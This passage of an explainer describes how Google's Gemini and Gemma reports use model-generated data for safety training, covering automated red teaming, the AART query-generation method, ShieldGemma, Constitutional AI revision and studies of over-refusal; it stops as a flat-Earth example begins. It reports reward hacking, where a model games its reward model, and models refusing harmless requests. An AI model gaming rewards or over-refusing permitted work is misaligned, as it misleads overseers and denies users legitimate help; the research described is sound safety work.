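# Model-generated safety data in Google's Gemini and Gemma technical reports

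## The reports and the basics of safety training

Gemini and Gemma are related families of large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops both. Google introduced Gemini in December 2023. Gemma models are smaller, and Google publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and modify them. Some people ask these models for things Google does not want them to provide, such as instructions for making a weapon. Safety training teaches a model to handle such requests.

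That training needs difficult requests, good answers to them, and judgements about which answers are better. People or other models can write all of this data. Training or test data written by a model is called synthetic data. Google uses synthetic data in safety training, and most of what outsiders know about how it does so comes from the documents it publishes with its models.

### The documents

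A technical report is a long paper on how a developer built and tested a model. Google's first for the Gemini family, *Gemini* (2023), covers the model's architecture, the chips used to train it, training data, benchmark results and safety testing. A model card is a short summary in a standard format. In its 2024 update on responsible AI, Google traced the format to a 2019 research paper and compared the cards to nutrition labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers data, hardware, intended uses, known limitations and safety results in eight pages, and Google may update it after release. Cards also refer readers to other cards for some details. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card for safety policies.

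At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card on 9 April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune reported that Google then published a six-page card and promised a more detailed technical report once the final models were fully available. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The longer document, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June and also covers the Gemini 2.0 models.

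The open models have their own series of reports, from *Gemma* (2024) through Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Google chose another format for its newest large model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards, dangerous capabilities and the risk of losing control of the model in more than ninety pages. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach the same month in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

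| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, later revised | *Gemini* (Gemini 1.0) | Technical report |
| 2024 | *Gemma* (Gemma 1) | Technical report |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 report | Technical report |
| 2024 | Gemma 2 report | Technical report |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 report | Technical report |
| 17 June 2025 | *Gemini 2.5* | Technical report |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro card | Model card |
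| 2026 | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Technical report |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon report | Safety and security report |
| 13 October 2026 | Dragan and Popa | Blog post |

### What Google's policies cover

Google's safety policies are its written rules on what its models must not produce. In both *Gemini 2.5* and the Gemini 3 Pro card they cover six areas:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
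- hate speech, such as text that dehumanises a protected group
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide or instructions for harmful activities
- harassment, such as incitement to violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

The list has varied. The areas named in 2023 included "malicious content" but not sexually explicit material or medical advice, although the Gemini team did test for bad medical advice. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists five areas and omits the medical one without giving a reason. Individual products have additional rules, such as extra protection for users under 18. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* state the rules in plainer language and give more specific examples. For instance, they specify that instructions for self-harm include those that promote eating disorders.

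Six headings are too coarse for building a training set, so for Gemini 1.0 the team divided the policies into about 20 harm types, among them hate speech, unfounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. Google uses the term "harm-inducing query" for a request that is likely to make a model without safety training violate the policies. These queries are a small share of what users send, but safety training concentrates on them.

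*Gemini 2.5* also describes what Google wants its models to do. They should refuse only if no response could meet the user's goal within the policies, and a necessary refusal should be respectful and make no assumptions about the user's intent. Declining a request that the policies allow the model to answer (over-refusal) is also a failure by these standards.

### How a text predictor becomes a chat model

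A user might ask which cleaning products they should never mix and what happens if they do. The question could come from a parent or from someone hoping to produce a toxic gas. The policy on dangerous content is relevant, but a flat refusal would withhold a warning that manufacturers print on the bottle.

A large language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text from web pages, books, code and other sources. It learns a lot this way, including about bleach, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given the cleaning question, it may continue with an answer, with five more questions as in a quiz, or with bad advice like that found on an internet forum. Further training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. *Gemini* describes four steps in this process.

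The team first collects prompts, the inputs that users might send, including ones that continue a longer conversation. All the later steps draw on this collection, so someone has to think of the cleaning question, or one similar enough for the training to carry over. Otherwise the model's response depends on what it happened to learn from other examples.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Here the example might warn against mixing bleach with ammonia or acids, explain that the fumes damage the lungs, and advise anyone exposed to get into fresh air and seek help. It would leave out quantities and methods for producing the gas. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example response, training adjusts the weights to reduce

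−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The model learns to assign a higher probability to each token of the good answer, given the question and the part of the answer already written. The examples include markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The Gemma team warns that a fine-tuned model will very likely produce worse text without these markers.

Imitation shows the model one good answer, but not which other answers would be worse or by how much. The third step supplies that information. The team has the model generate several responses to the cleaning question, perhaps a refusal, the warning described above, and a set of instructions with proportions. A rater then records which is better, and these records are called preference data. The Gemini team notes that, for many capabilities, comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. It also found that the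 value of the ratings depends heavily on the choice of prompts and on how it samples the candidate responses. If every candidate is a refusal, even a careful rater can teach the model little about when to answer.

Preference data train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The Gemma team used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise choices into scores:

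P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the warning scores 1.5 and the refusal −0.5, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the warning about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has seen.

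The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes its own answers to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the preferences come from people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a test of a Gemini Pro version with image understanding, raters favoured the model trained with SFT and RLHF over the one trained with SFT alone by 0.223 ± 0.06, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The test measured general quality on image tasks, not safety.

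A reward model only approximates its raters' preferences. Given enough training, the chat model can find answers that score well but that people would dislike, a problem known as reward hacking. If raters favoured cautious wording, for instance, the cleaning answer might turn into a page of warnings with no information. The Gemini team describes the remedy as a cycle in which reinforcement learning pushes the reward model to its limits, and new evaluations and data then improve it.

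### Where a model can take a person's place

For the cleaning question, a person or a substitute had to write the query, write the example response and judge the candidates. The research literature has a name for using a model in each role. Automated red teaming uses models to search for queries that make another model fail. In constitutional revision, a model rewrites responses, or chooses among them, according to written principles. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. A critic is a prompted model that grades responses against a written rubric during training. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher.

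One reason for these substitutions is that safety training requires many examples. Covering about 20 harm types, a dozen languages and, say, ten kinds of use, from essay writing to programming, would take about 2,400 examples at one per combination. Real products are likely to need more, since a conversation can run for many turns and include images or audio.

Developers also need safety data quickly, because users keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests. *Gemini* says it is often logistically difficult to fix a newly discovered pattern quickly while making sure the fix works on different patterns. A team with a suitable model can change an instruction and generate new examples the same day, which is faster than briefing human writers and raters, waiting for their work and checking it.

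The third reason is to protect the workers who rate harmful material. They read or look at it for hours, and images can be more distressing than text. For its tests with images, the Gemini team gave raters special training, limited the time they spent on harmful content each day and offered them wellbeing support. A model that takes over part of the work reduces that exposure, though people still need to look at some of the material to check the model's judgments.

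Synthetic data also has problems, and more of it does not necessarily help. A model given the same instruction a thousand times tends to return many versions of a few ideas. It might write hundreds of questions about bleach and none about pool chemicals. Such gaps matter because safety training does not always carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The Gemini team found that its text-only safety examples were ineffective against harm-inducing queries that combined text with an image, and had to create separate training data for those. Translation can leave gaps too, because hate speech targets different groups in the United States and Japan. American examples translated into Japanese would miss some of what matters there, so the team brought in local experts.

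A model's errors can also spread to models trained on its answers. Suppose the model that writes the example answers wrongly warns that baking soda and vinegar make a poisonous gas, when they make carbon dioxide. Every answer it writes on the subject may repeat the warning, and a grader built from the same model may approve it. Human writers make mistakes too, but different writers are less likely to make the same one every time. The Gemma team filters its synthetic data for a related fault, "mistaken self-identification", which presumably refers to responses in which a model gives the wrong name or maker for itself. A model trained on those responses would learn to repeat the mistake.

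Over-refusal is perhaps the easiest fault to introduce by accident. A refusal almost never breaks a content policy, so a process that checks answers only for violations will accept "I can't help with that" as a response to the cleaning question. A chat model trained on enough such examples will learn to refuse harmless requests. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 generation but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Those refusals may have had a different cause, but Google made reducing them a goal in training the next generation.

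## How models generate harmful queries for training

Real conversations are a poor source of harm-inducing queries. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents Google models that detect policy violations, such queries are rare and lack variety, and using them raises privacy concerns. For Gemini too, Google creates these queries deliberately, partly with language models.

### The procedure for Gemini 1.0

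The Gemini team looked for queries of each of its roughly 20 harm types across a wide variety of use cases. *Gemini* names only a few of the types and doesn't list the use cases, though the team's tests ranged from code generation to text editing. Covering many use cases matters because users can ask for the same harmful content in many forms. A model that has learned to refuse to write an essay insulting an ethnic group may still write the insults as song lyrics or as sample data for a program.

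The queries came from three sources. Policy experts and engineers wrote some by hand, starting from failures they had observed. If a model gave bad advice about mixing cleaning products, for instance, an engineer could write several variants of the question that led to it. These queries target known weaknesses, but they are slow to write and can't start from failures no one has noticed.

The team also prompted "high-capability language models" to write queries. The prompts combined an instruction based on a policy with seed keywords, such as the hate speech policy with words for a particular demographic group. Seed keywords help vary the output. For example, "bleach" and "pool chemicals" would produce different questions from the same instruction. The team did not name the models or publish the instructions.

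Automated red teaming supplied the remaining queries, which had made a model break the policies during evaluations. These queries are known to have caused a failure, while those written to an instruction are only guesses about what might. But the search selects for any query that succeeds, so it can return many that exploit the same weakness. Its results also apply to only one version of the model, so the team has to search again after retraining.

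The first version of *Gemini*, from December 2023, listed only the experts and the prompted models as sources of harmful queries. It also described how the team ran the queries on Gemini models, compared the responses side by side, and created more training examples for the areas where it detected risks. The revised version added automated red teaming and specified that the experts worked from observed failures. Either the team had expanded the procedure by then or it had decided to describe more of it.

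The team used harm-inducing queries in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it chose queries and responses based on observed patterns of failure and its overall list of policy areas, then collected preference data on them. Relying on observed failures alone would have left out policy areas where nobody had yet found a problem.

### Images and regions

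A query can be harmful because of how its text and image combine, which is one likely reason the team's text-only safety examples failed on such queries. For example, "What is this person like?" is harmless on its own but can invite a slur when paired with a photograph of a stranger. The team's early tests had shown that models could write captions that broke the policies when given adversarial images and questions.

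For the separate multimodal training sets that followed, the main difficulties were finding images as varied as those users send and developing better tools to sort harmful combinations into categories. Experienced content moderators found the images and wrote the questions for the team's test set, because generated images might not have reflected what users upload. *Gemini* does not identify who or what wrote the multimodal training queries, so the training sets may have contained little synthetic data. It also gives no figure for how badly the text-only examples failed.

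To account for regional differences, the team used human judgement earlier in the process. Experts in each locale identified the topics that mattered there, and the team used those topics to generate fine-tuning data. The description is consistent with the experts' topics replacing the seed keywords in a prompt and a model writing the queries, but the team did not say which steps were done by people and which by a model.

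### The account for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5

In *Gemini 2.5*, the team found adversarial prompts for supervised fine-tuning either by using "existing models and tools" to probe Gemini's "attack surface" (the ways someone could provoke a bad response) or by relying on "human interactions" to discover harmful behaviour. For reinforcement learning, and for improving the reward model and critic, the prompts came from "human-model or model-model interactions". In both cases, the team aimed to cover its policies across common use cases.

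"Model-model interactions" most naturally means that one model plays the user and another responds. Google's automated red teaming for Gemini 2.5 works this way, and Google confirms that the failures it finds go into training data. The phrase could also cover simpler arrangements, such as a model writing single questions in bulk. The account doesn't give the number of harm types or the share of queries that models wrote, and it doesn't mention seed keywords.

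For Gemini 1.0, the team defined its queries by the harm they were likely to cause. For the later models, it also looked for cases where Gemini refused even though it could have given a helpful answer within the policies. Finding these cases requires legitimate requests that look dangerous, such as the question about which cleaning products not to mix.

### AI-Assisted Red-Teaming

Google's Gemini reports include no prompts for generating queries, but researchers at the company have published a full set for a similar task. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson et al., 2023) introduced AI-Assisted Red-Teaming, a method designed to produce test sets for new products. Like the prompting method for Gemini 1.0, it uses a policy and lists of terms to vary. No report confirms that Google used it to train Gemini, and neither *Gemini* nor *Gemini 2.5* cites it.

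The researchers demonstrated the method on an imaginary English-language text generator with users all over the world. Its developers' main worry is that people will use it to get help with dangerous or illegal activities. The researchers first asked one of Google's PaLM models, which preceded Gemini, to list 100 broad concepts of dangerous or illegal activity, 100 kinds of written text, and the regions of the world as the United Nations defines them. The published lists contain 70 concepts, 74 kinds of written text and 26 regions.

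The next step is for people to edit these lists, which contain mistakes. The entries for the most dangerous crimes and activities include circuses, horse racing and landfills. "Kidnapping" and "kidnappings" appear as separate concepts, and one of the 74 formats is a stray sentence in which the model introduces more examples. A team using the method would remove such entries and decide how many queries to generate for each remaining term. Radharapu and colleagues call this review critical in real use, but they skipped it in the demonstration to show the range of the raw output.

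A template then combines the lists. The researchers ran it twice for each concept, each time with three formats and three regions drawn at random. The template instructs the model to write queries that concern the concept, ask for a text in one of the formats, and mention local places, people or slang. Before writing each query, the model must explain why the query is harmful, how it suits the region and why it counts as a request for that format. This is a variation on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and is meant to keep the query consistent with its specification.

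The explanations also label each query by topic, region and format. Because the output is in JSON, a text format that programs can read, a team can count how many queries cover each region without paying annotators. The demonstration produced 3,269 queries after the researchers' program discarded 144 malformed lines, about 4% of the total.

The lists allow 70 × 74 × 26 = 134,680 combinations. Each run of the template offered nine pairs of format and region, so 140 runs could cover at most 1,260 combinations, or less than 1% of the total. Random draws spread these across the whole range but cannot guarantee that any particular combination appears.

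Radharapu and colleagues compared their queries with four public datasets and with a set made by adapting an automated method from Perez and colleagues (2022). They searched each set for keywords and divided the number of matches by the number of queries. Their own set scored 0.384 for dangerous concepts, against 0.210 for the adapted method and 0.032 for a large set that people had written for Anthropic. For regions it scored 0.410, and no other set exceeded 0.03. The comparison is strongly biased towards the new method because the keywords came from the same lists that went into its template, and because the human-written sets served other purposes. Even so, the figures show that an existing dataset may miss most of what needs testing in a new product.

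The researchers manually checked 120 queries and judged 92.5% of them good enough for adversarial testing. Almost all concerned the assigned concept (99.2%) and region (96.7%), but only 85% asked for one of the assigned formats in a plausible way. Many of the failures were stock questions about how to escape punishment. A few contained unfilled blanks such as "[city, country]", and one asked where in Micronesia to buy "sokehs", although Sokehs is a municipality there. Such mistakes suggest why the Gemini team turned to local experts for its regional topics.

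Coverage was also uneven. Five regions, including Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of all region mentions. How-to guides made up 5% of the queries, while 13 other formats appeared once each. Because the queries are labeled, a team can see these imbalances and correct them by changing the lists or the sampling. It is harder to correct for kinds of queries the model never generates. The researchers warn that the method may overlook new forms of attack, such as techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and that rare problems still require human experts. They also leave open whether generating more queries would keep adding variety.

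Google has used the recipe to make training data in at least one case. The *ShieldGemma* team used it to generate queries with Gemini, and trained its violation detectors mainly on the results. The queries were all in English and limited to hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. A model first listed topics and subtopics, explained why each could be harmful, and listed uses such as emails and tweets. Gemini then wrote queries for combinations of these with a locale. The team's published example, for hate speech in the United Kingdom, is a request for a report on how bossy and temperamental head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, so the query may not violate the hate speech policy. The team acknowledged that the generator does not always produce violations and left the final label to human raters.

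### From combinations to a usable set

A worked example shows how quickly a set of generated queries grows and shrinks. The 20 harm types come from Gemini 1.0, and the rate of malformed output comes from the AI-Assisted Red-Teaming demonstration. The other numbers are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the lists | 20 harm types × 10 use cases × 12 regions × 5 seed keywords | 12,000 combinations |
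| Generate | 3 queries per combination | 36,000 queries |
| Discard malformed output | 4.2% | about 34,500 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 30% of the remainder | about 24,100 |
| Remove harmless queries | 40% of the remainder | about 14,500 |
| Select queries the current model handles badly | 10% of the remainder | about 1,450 |

The 14,500 harmful queries would average more than one per combination, but they would not cover every combination. Each original query has about a 40% chance of remaining in the final set. If losses were random, a combination would have about a 22% chance (0.6³) of losing all three of its queries, which would leave about 2,600 of the 12,000 combinations with none. Real losses are likely to cluster, because some keywords make little sense in some regions and a generator may produce no harmful queries for certain harm types. It is therefore better for a developer to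 count the remaining queries for each combination and generate more where they are missing than to raise the overall number.

The last row depends on what the developer wants. Queries that the model handles badly show where it needs new examples, and the Gemini 2.5 team revised responses when it found such cases. The other 13,000 or so queries could still help the developer check that later training does not undo good behaviour.

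The *ShieldGemma* team generated 100,000 examples, half of them queries alone and half queries paired with responses. It then used one model to suggest ways to make a batch more varied or more difficult, and another to write 20,000 more examples based on those suggestions. Another 14,000 came from a public Anthropic dataset. From these 134,000 examples, the team selected 15,000 for human labelling.

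To choose examples, the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar examples into clusters. An earlier Gemma model estimated the probability p that each example violated a policy. The team favoured examples with p close to 0.5, where the model was least certain, and took them from the clusters in turn so that no topic could dominate. It also kept 10% of the examples about which the model was confident, in case the model was wrong.

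The 119,000 rejected examples were not necessarily bad, because the team chose the final size to limit labelling work and to match the amount of training data used for a competing detector. Three people then labelled each selected example, and the majority decided. Of the 4,500 examples reserved for testing, they found 2,671 (59%) to be benign. The team had deliberately requested some benign examples and its selection favoured borderline ones, so this figure does not measure how often the generator failed. It does show that it would be unsafe to assume everything in such a set is harmful.

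### Cautious generators and mislabelled queries

Safety-trained models are in some ways bad at writing harmful queries. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, based on their work at IBM on open-source software that turns a written policy into training data. They found that when a model is told to write "unsafe" questions, the questions reflect its own training about what is unsafe rather than the policy the developer wants to teach.

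One of Baracaldo and colleagues' sample policies is for a tourism chatbot in a country that prohibits alcohol. The chatbot must not recommend a brewery, but most models would consider a question about breweries ordinary and would be unlikely to offer it as an example of an unsafe query. On seriously harmful subjects, the generator may instead refuse, or write a query so mild that any model could answer it safely. Baracaldo and colleagues found that for some risks the open models they used could not easily produce malicious queries.

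Mild queries waste space and can also teach the model to over-refuse. IBM's software pairs each query with a refusal, even if the query is harmless. Gemini's recipe won't necessarily fail in exactly this way, because the team writes responses that aim to be helpful as well as safe. The risk remains in any process that treats a query as harmful only because the generator was told to write a harmful one.

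To address these problems, the IBM software inserts each policy's list of what a response must not include into the generator's instructions, along with a few example queries. It then removes near-duplicates by comparing the wording of new queries with the examples and with one another. A separate model called Granite Guardian checks each query against the policy and keeps only those it classifies as unsafe. The software repeats these steps with a new random choice of examples until it has produced the requested number of queries.

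Compared with an earlier version that did not use policies, the new one filtered out benign queries that were worded like malicious ones. When a generator could not write malicious queries about some risk, the old version filled the dataset with safe ones without warning, while the new version revealed the problem sooner. The remedy was to give the generator more examples. Baracaldo and colleagues report this without figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

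Their deduplication can miss paraphrases because it uses ROUGE, which measures how much wording two texts share. The sample configuration sets the threshold to 1.0, the highest possible score, so it presumably removes only queries that match word for word. Clustering by meaning, as the *ShieldGemma* team did, should catch more paraphrases. Repetition can also begin in the policies, before any query is written. The IBM researchers started with policies for 102 risks and had 80 after legal and technical experts merged duplicates and reorganised the list.

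Correct labels do not fully prevent over-refusal, because harmful queries usually contain a lot of harmless wording. To study what a model learns from that wording, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training queries so that only innocent content remained. For example, a query about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them from a filing cabinet legally and securely. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten queries. After fine-tuning only on harmful queries paired with refusals, it refused all the rewritten queries. Even when ordinary helpful examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71%.

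The effect weakened as the wording moved further from the original, and in that mixed training the refusal rate fell to 45% for the loosest paraphrases. This suggested that the helpful examples should closely resemble the harmful ones, so Xue and colleagues used the rewritten queries as examples of requests to answer. A model trained with 248 of these refused 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96% for a model trained with about 22,000 general-purpose examples. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rates were 59% and almost 100%, respectively.

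However, the model became less safe. On one set of harmful requests, the share it did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The experiment was also an extreme case, in which a model refused nearly all school mathematics. The researchers used small open models and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Their results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it would occur in a model like Gemini.

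Developers can also generate harmless but alarming queries from scratch. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set called FakeHarm with 18 types of these queries, including words with both a dangerous and an innocent meaning, historical discussion, and violent themes in fiction. A request to "kill" a frozen computer program would be an example of the first type. The generator writes five short prompts for each combination of terms, and a separate safety classifier removes any that are truly harmful. Another filter removes prompts if the model in training did not produce a verified helpful answer to them. Every remaining prompt therefore has a good response, but the filter may also remove some of the requests that the model most needs to learn to answer.

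## How models write responses that follow Google's policies

A fine-tuning example pairs a harmful query with a response the model should learn to imitate. Google uses models to write some of these responses, with a method it calls "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Google has published only a few sentences about its method, while Anthropic published each step of its own, including the instructions it gave the model. The Anthropic paper is therefore the best guide to how such a method works and which of Google's undisclosed details are likely to matter.

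### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful outputs. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests. In the supervised stage, this model rewrote its own bad answers, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rewrites. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses, and its judgements of harmlessness replaced human ones.

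In one published example, a model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Its first answer recommended busy hours and small items. The model was then told to identify what was wrong with that answer, and it wrote that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. Finally, it was told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes to anyone struggling to afford groceries.

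A critique instruction and its matching revision instruction together form a principle, and the 16 principles form the constitution. Many concern harm in general, while others single out sexism, crime or content unsuitable for young children. Each round uses a principle drawn at random, and each prompt goes through four rounds. If x is the prompt, y₀ the first answer and pₖ the principle for round k, the model M samples a critique c and then a revision y:

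cₖ ~ M(x, yₖ₋₁, pₖ)

yₖ ~ M(x, yₖ₋₁, cₖ, pₖ)

The fine-tuning examples contain only the prompt x and the revised answers y₁ to y₄, not the principles or critiques. The new model therefore learns to give the improved kind of answer without being given a principle first.

Bai and colleagues applied the procedure to 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model generated the rest. The answer to each prompt was revised four times, which makes about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the new model helpful, they added two answers from the helpful model for each of 135,296 ordinary requests. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the mixture.

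Crowdworkers who compared the resulting models in open-ended conversations rated the fine-tuned model as more harmless but less helpful than the purely helpful one. It was still more harmful than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of both qualities. The constitutional models became more harmless than that model only after the second stage. Supervised revision alone was partly successful, which fits the researchers' aim of moving the model's answers in the right direction so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration.

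The researchers also examined which parts of the procedure mattered, scoring the answers with a preference model trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. After reading samples, the researchers judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Writing a critique first helped small models, but large ones did about as well when they revised directly. Using more principles did not significantly change the harmlessness score, though the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied. They warned that high scores are less reliable, so the measured gains from later revisions are less certain.

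Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In the grocery example, the third critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already did. The fourth was that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, probably because the randomly drawn principle was about children. The final revision no longer mentioned the law.

The wording of the principles may explain some of these errors. Most are instructions to look for harm, and one is to give the "strongest argument" that the answer was harmful. A model given such an instruction is likely to object even when the answer is fine. None of the 16 principles for this stage has the model check whether an answer withheld help it could safely have given. Repeated revision can therefore make an answer more cautious without making it safer.

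### The recipe for Gemini 1.0

According to *Gemini*, the team used "variants of Google's content policy language" as its constitutions. It put this language into a model's instructions and had the model revise responses and choose between several candidates. The team then used the results as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Different types of query had different constitutions. The team gives only one example, sensitive controversies such as elections, where it encouraged the model to stay neutral. If a user asked which party deserved their vote, a draft that picked one might become a summary of what each party proposes. Taking sides in an election is not one of the harms in Google's main policy list, so the constitutions evidently covered how to answer as well as what to leave out.

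Matching the constitution to the query avoids the problem in the grocery example, where an irrelevant principle made the answer worse. But it requires the team to know what type of harm each query involves. The Gemini team would already have known this for many of its queries, because it generated them from a list of harm types.

Anthropic's supervised stage doesn't include this choice between candidates. Bai and colleagues had a model choose between responses only in the second stage, to produce preference data. Choosing earlier can improve the examples. If each candidate independently has a 60% chance of being good, at least one of three will be good about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But the benefit depends on the model recognising the good one, so its criteria need to cover helpfulness as well as policy violations.

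The team also credits language models' "zero-shot reasoning abilities", meaning that a model can work through a task from instructions alone, without worked examples. Anthropic's model needed examples, because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. The Gemini team may have left them out, but its description doesn't settle the point. Many other details are missing too:

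| Step | Constitutional AI, supervised stage | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that revises | Anthropic's helpful-only model | A language model, unnamed |
| Principles | 16, published in full | Variants of Google's content policy, unpublished |
| Choice of principle | Random | By type of query |
| Critique before revision | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Revisions per response | Four | Undisclosed |
| Choice among candidates | None | Yes, but number and criteria undisclosed |
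| Human review of revised responses | None described | Undisclosed |
| Number of revised responses | About 731,000 | Undisclosed |

Anthropic's results suggest that some of these gaps matter less than others. If the first revision produces most of the improvement and large models hardly need critiques, then the number of rounds and the presence of a critique probably made little difference to how safe Gemini's examples were. The text of the constitutions and the criteria for choosing candidates matter more, because they determine what counts as a good response. Two developers could follow the same steps and end up with one assistant that explains which cleaning products not to mix and another that declines to discuss them.

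The amount of human review also matters because people can catch errors that persist when one model writes, revises and selects the responses.

### How Google's account changed

The recipe had a larger role in the first version of *Gemini*, where the team said they "heavily rely on" it to produce responses at scale. They also reported that in Gemini Pro, the middle of the three model sizes, the "overall recipe" had mitigated most of the text harms they had identified, without any perceptible decrease in helpfulness.

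The revised version's account of the recipe omits both statements. The fine-tuning data now includes "human collections" as well as the recipe's output. The team still describes the recipe as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. The revised version also adds different constitutions for different types of query, additional recipes based on chain-of-thought reasoning, and an example of a response before and after safety work.

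According to the new wording, people contributed some of the fine-tuning data. This does not necessarily mean that they contributed more than before, since the first version did not attribute all of the data to models. "Human collections" could mean that people wrote responses from scratch, edited them or selected them. No version gives the share that came from models.

Google has not given a reason for the deletion, and it doesn't mean that the Gemini Pro result was wrong. The revised safety section mainly concerns Gemini Advanced and the version of Gemini Ultra for developers, so a result for Pro may have seemed out of place. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the section's example of a safer response comes from a product that used Gemini Pro. The team may also have started to use more human data, or decided that the claim was too imprecise to repeat.

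The deleted result was weak evidence in any case. The team didn't report the size of the majority, the number of cases, or how it measured helpfulness. The team had already found these cases, so fixing them is little evidence of how the model would handle harmful queries the team had not yet seen. The "overall recipe" may include finding the weaknesses and fine-tuning on the new data, so the result doesn't show how much it helped to have a model revise responses.

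In the first version, the team also observed that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models. If so, a small number of careful human responses could have influenced Gemini Ultra more than their share of the data suggests.

### Teaching concepts instead of examples

The chain-of-thought recipes in the revised version are meant to make safety training carry over to new kinds of harmful query. The Gemini team based these recipes on its safety policies so that models would work with "safety policy concepts" rather than individual examples of harm.

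If a team finds that its model will explain how to make a toxic gas when asked to do so in a bedtime story, the team could add several dozen bedtime-story requests to the training data, each with a better response. The model might then refuse harmless requests for bedtime stories about chemists, yet still answer the same dangerous question when asked for a screenplay. Training based on whether a response contains instructions for causing harm would apply to both formats.

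The Gemini team does not make clear which model does the reasoning. A model might reason about the policy while it writes the training responses, much as Anthropic's model wrote critiques that the researchers later removed. Or the training examples might include the reasoning, so that Gemini would learn to think about the policy before it answers. Other companies have published methods that train models this way.

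*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Amazon. A model first lists the possible intentions behind a query, both innocent and malicious. It then reads five short policies, including one on being helpful and respectful, and writes reasoning and a draft response. Several copies of the model take turns correcting and extending this work until they agree or reach a limit. Finally, another copy removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies. The researchers included this step partly because training on repetitive reasoning can cause over-refusal.

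The Amazon team used 5,000 prompts from a public safety dataset and compared the results with those of a single model working alone. A separate model graded both on a scale from 1 to 5. The discussion raised the score for how faithfully the reasoning followed the policies from 3.85 to 4.27. The score for the responses themselves was already near the maximum and rose only from 4.85 to 4.91. Kumarage and colleagues nevertheless report that small open models became safer and harder to trick after training on the data, with acceptable effects on over-refusal and general ability.

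OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training models on the text of safety policies and on how to reason about them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI makes the fine-tuning data. A model receives a query, the relevant policy and an instruction to consult it, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt but keeps the reasoning, so that the trained model learns to recall the policy and apply it by itself.

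These methods show what a "chain-of-thought recipe" based on policies can look like, but both are newer than Gemini 1.0 and neither is evidence of what Google did. They may also depend on strong reasoning ability. Jin, Wu and colleagues note in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that researchers have rarely studied how well OpenAI's approach works in open models, which typically reason less well.

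### The flat-Earth landing page

The revised version of *Gemini* illustrates the effect of safety training with a request for a website's landing page. The user wants the page to say that the Earth is flat, have good imagery and feel credible.

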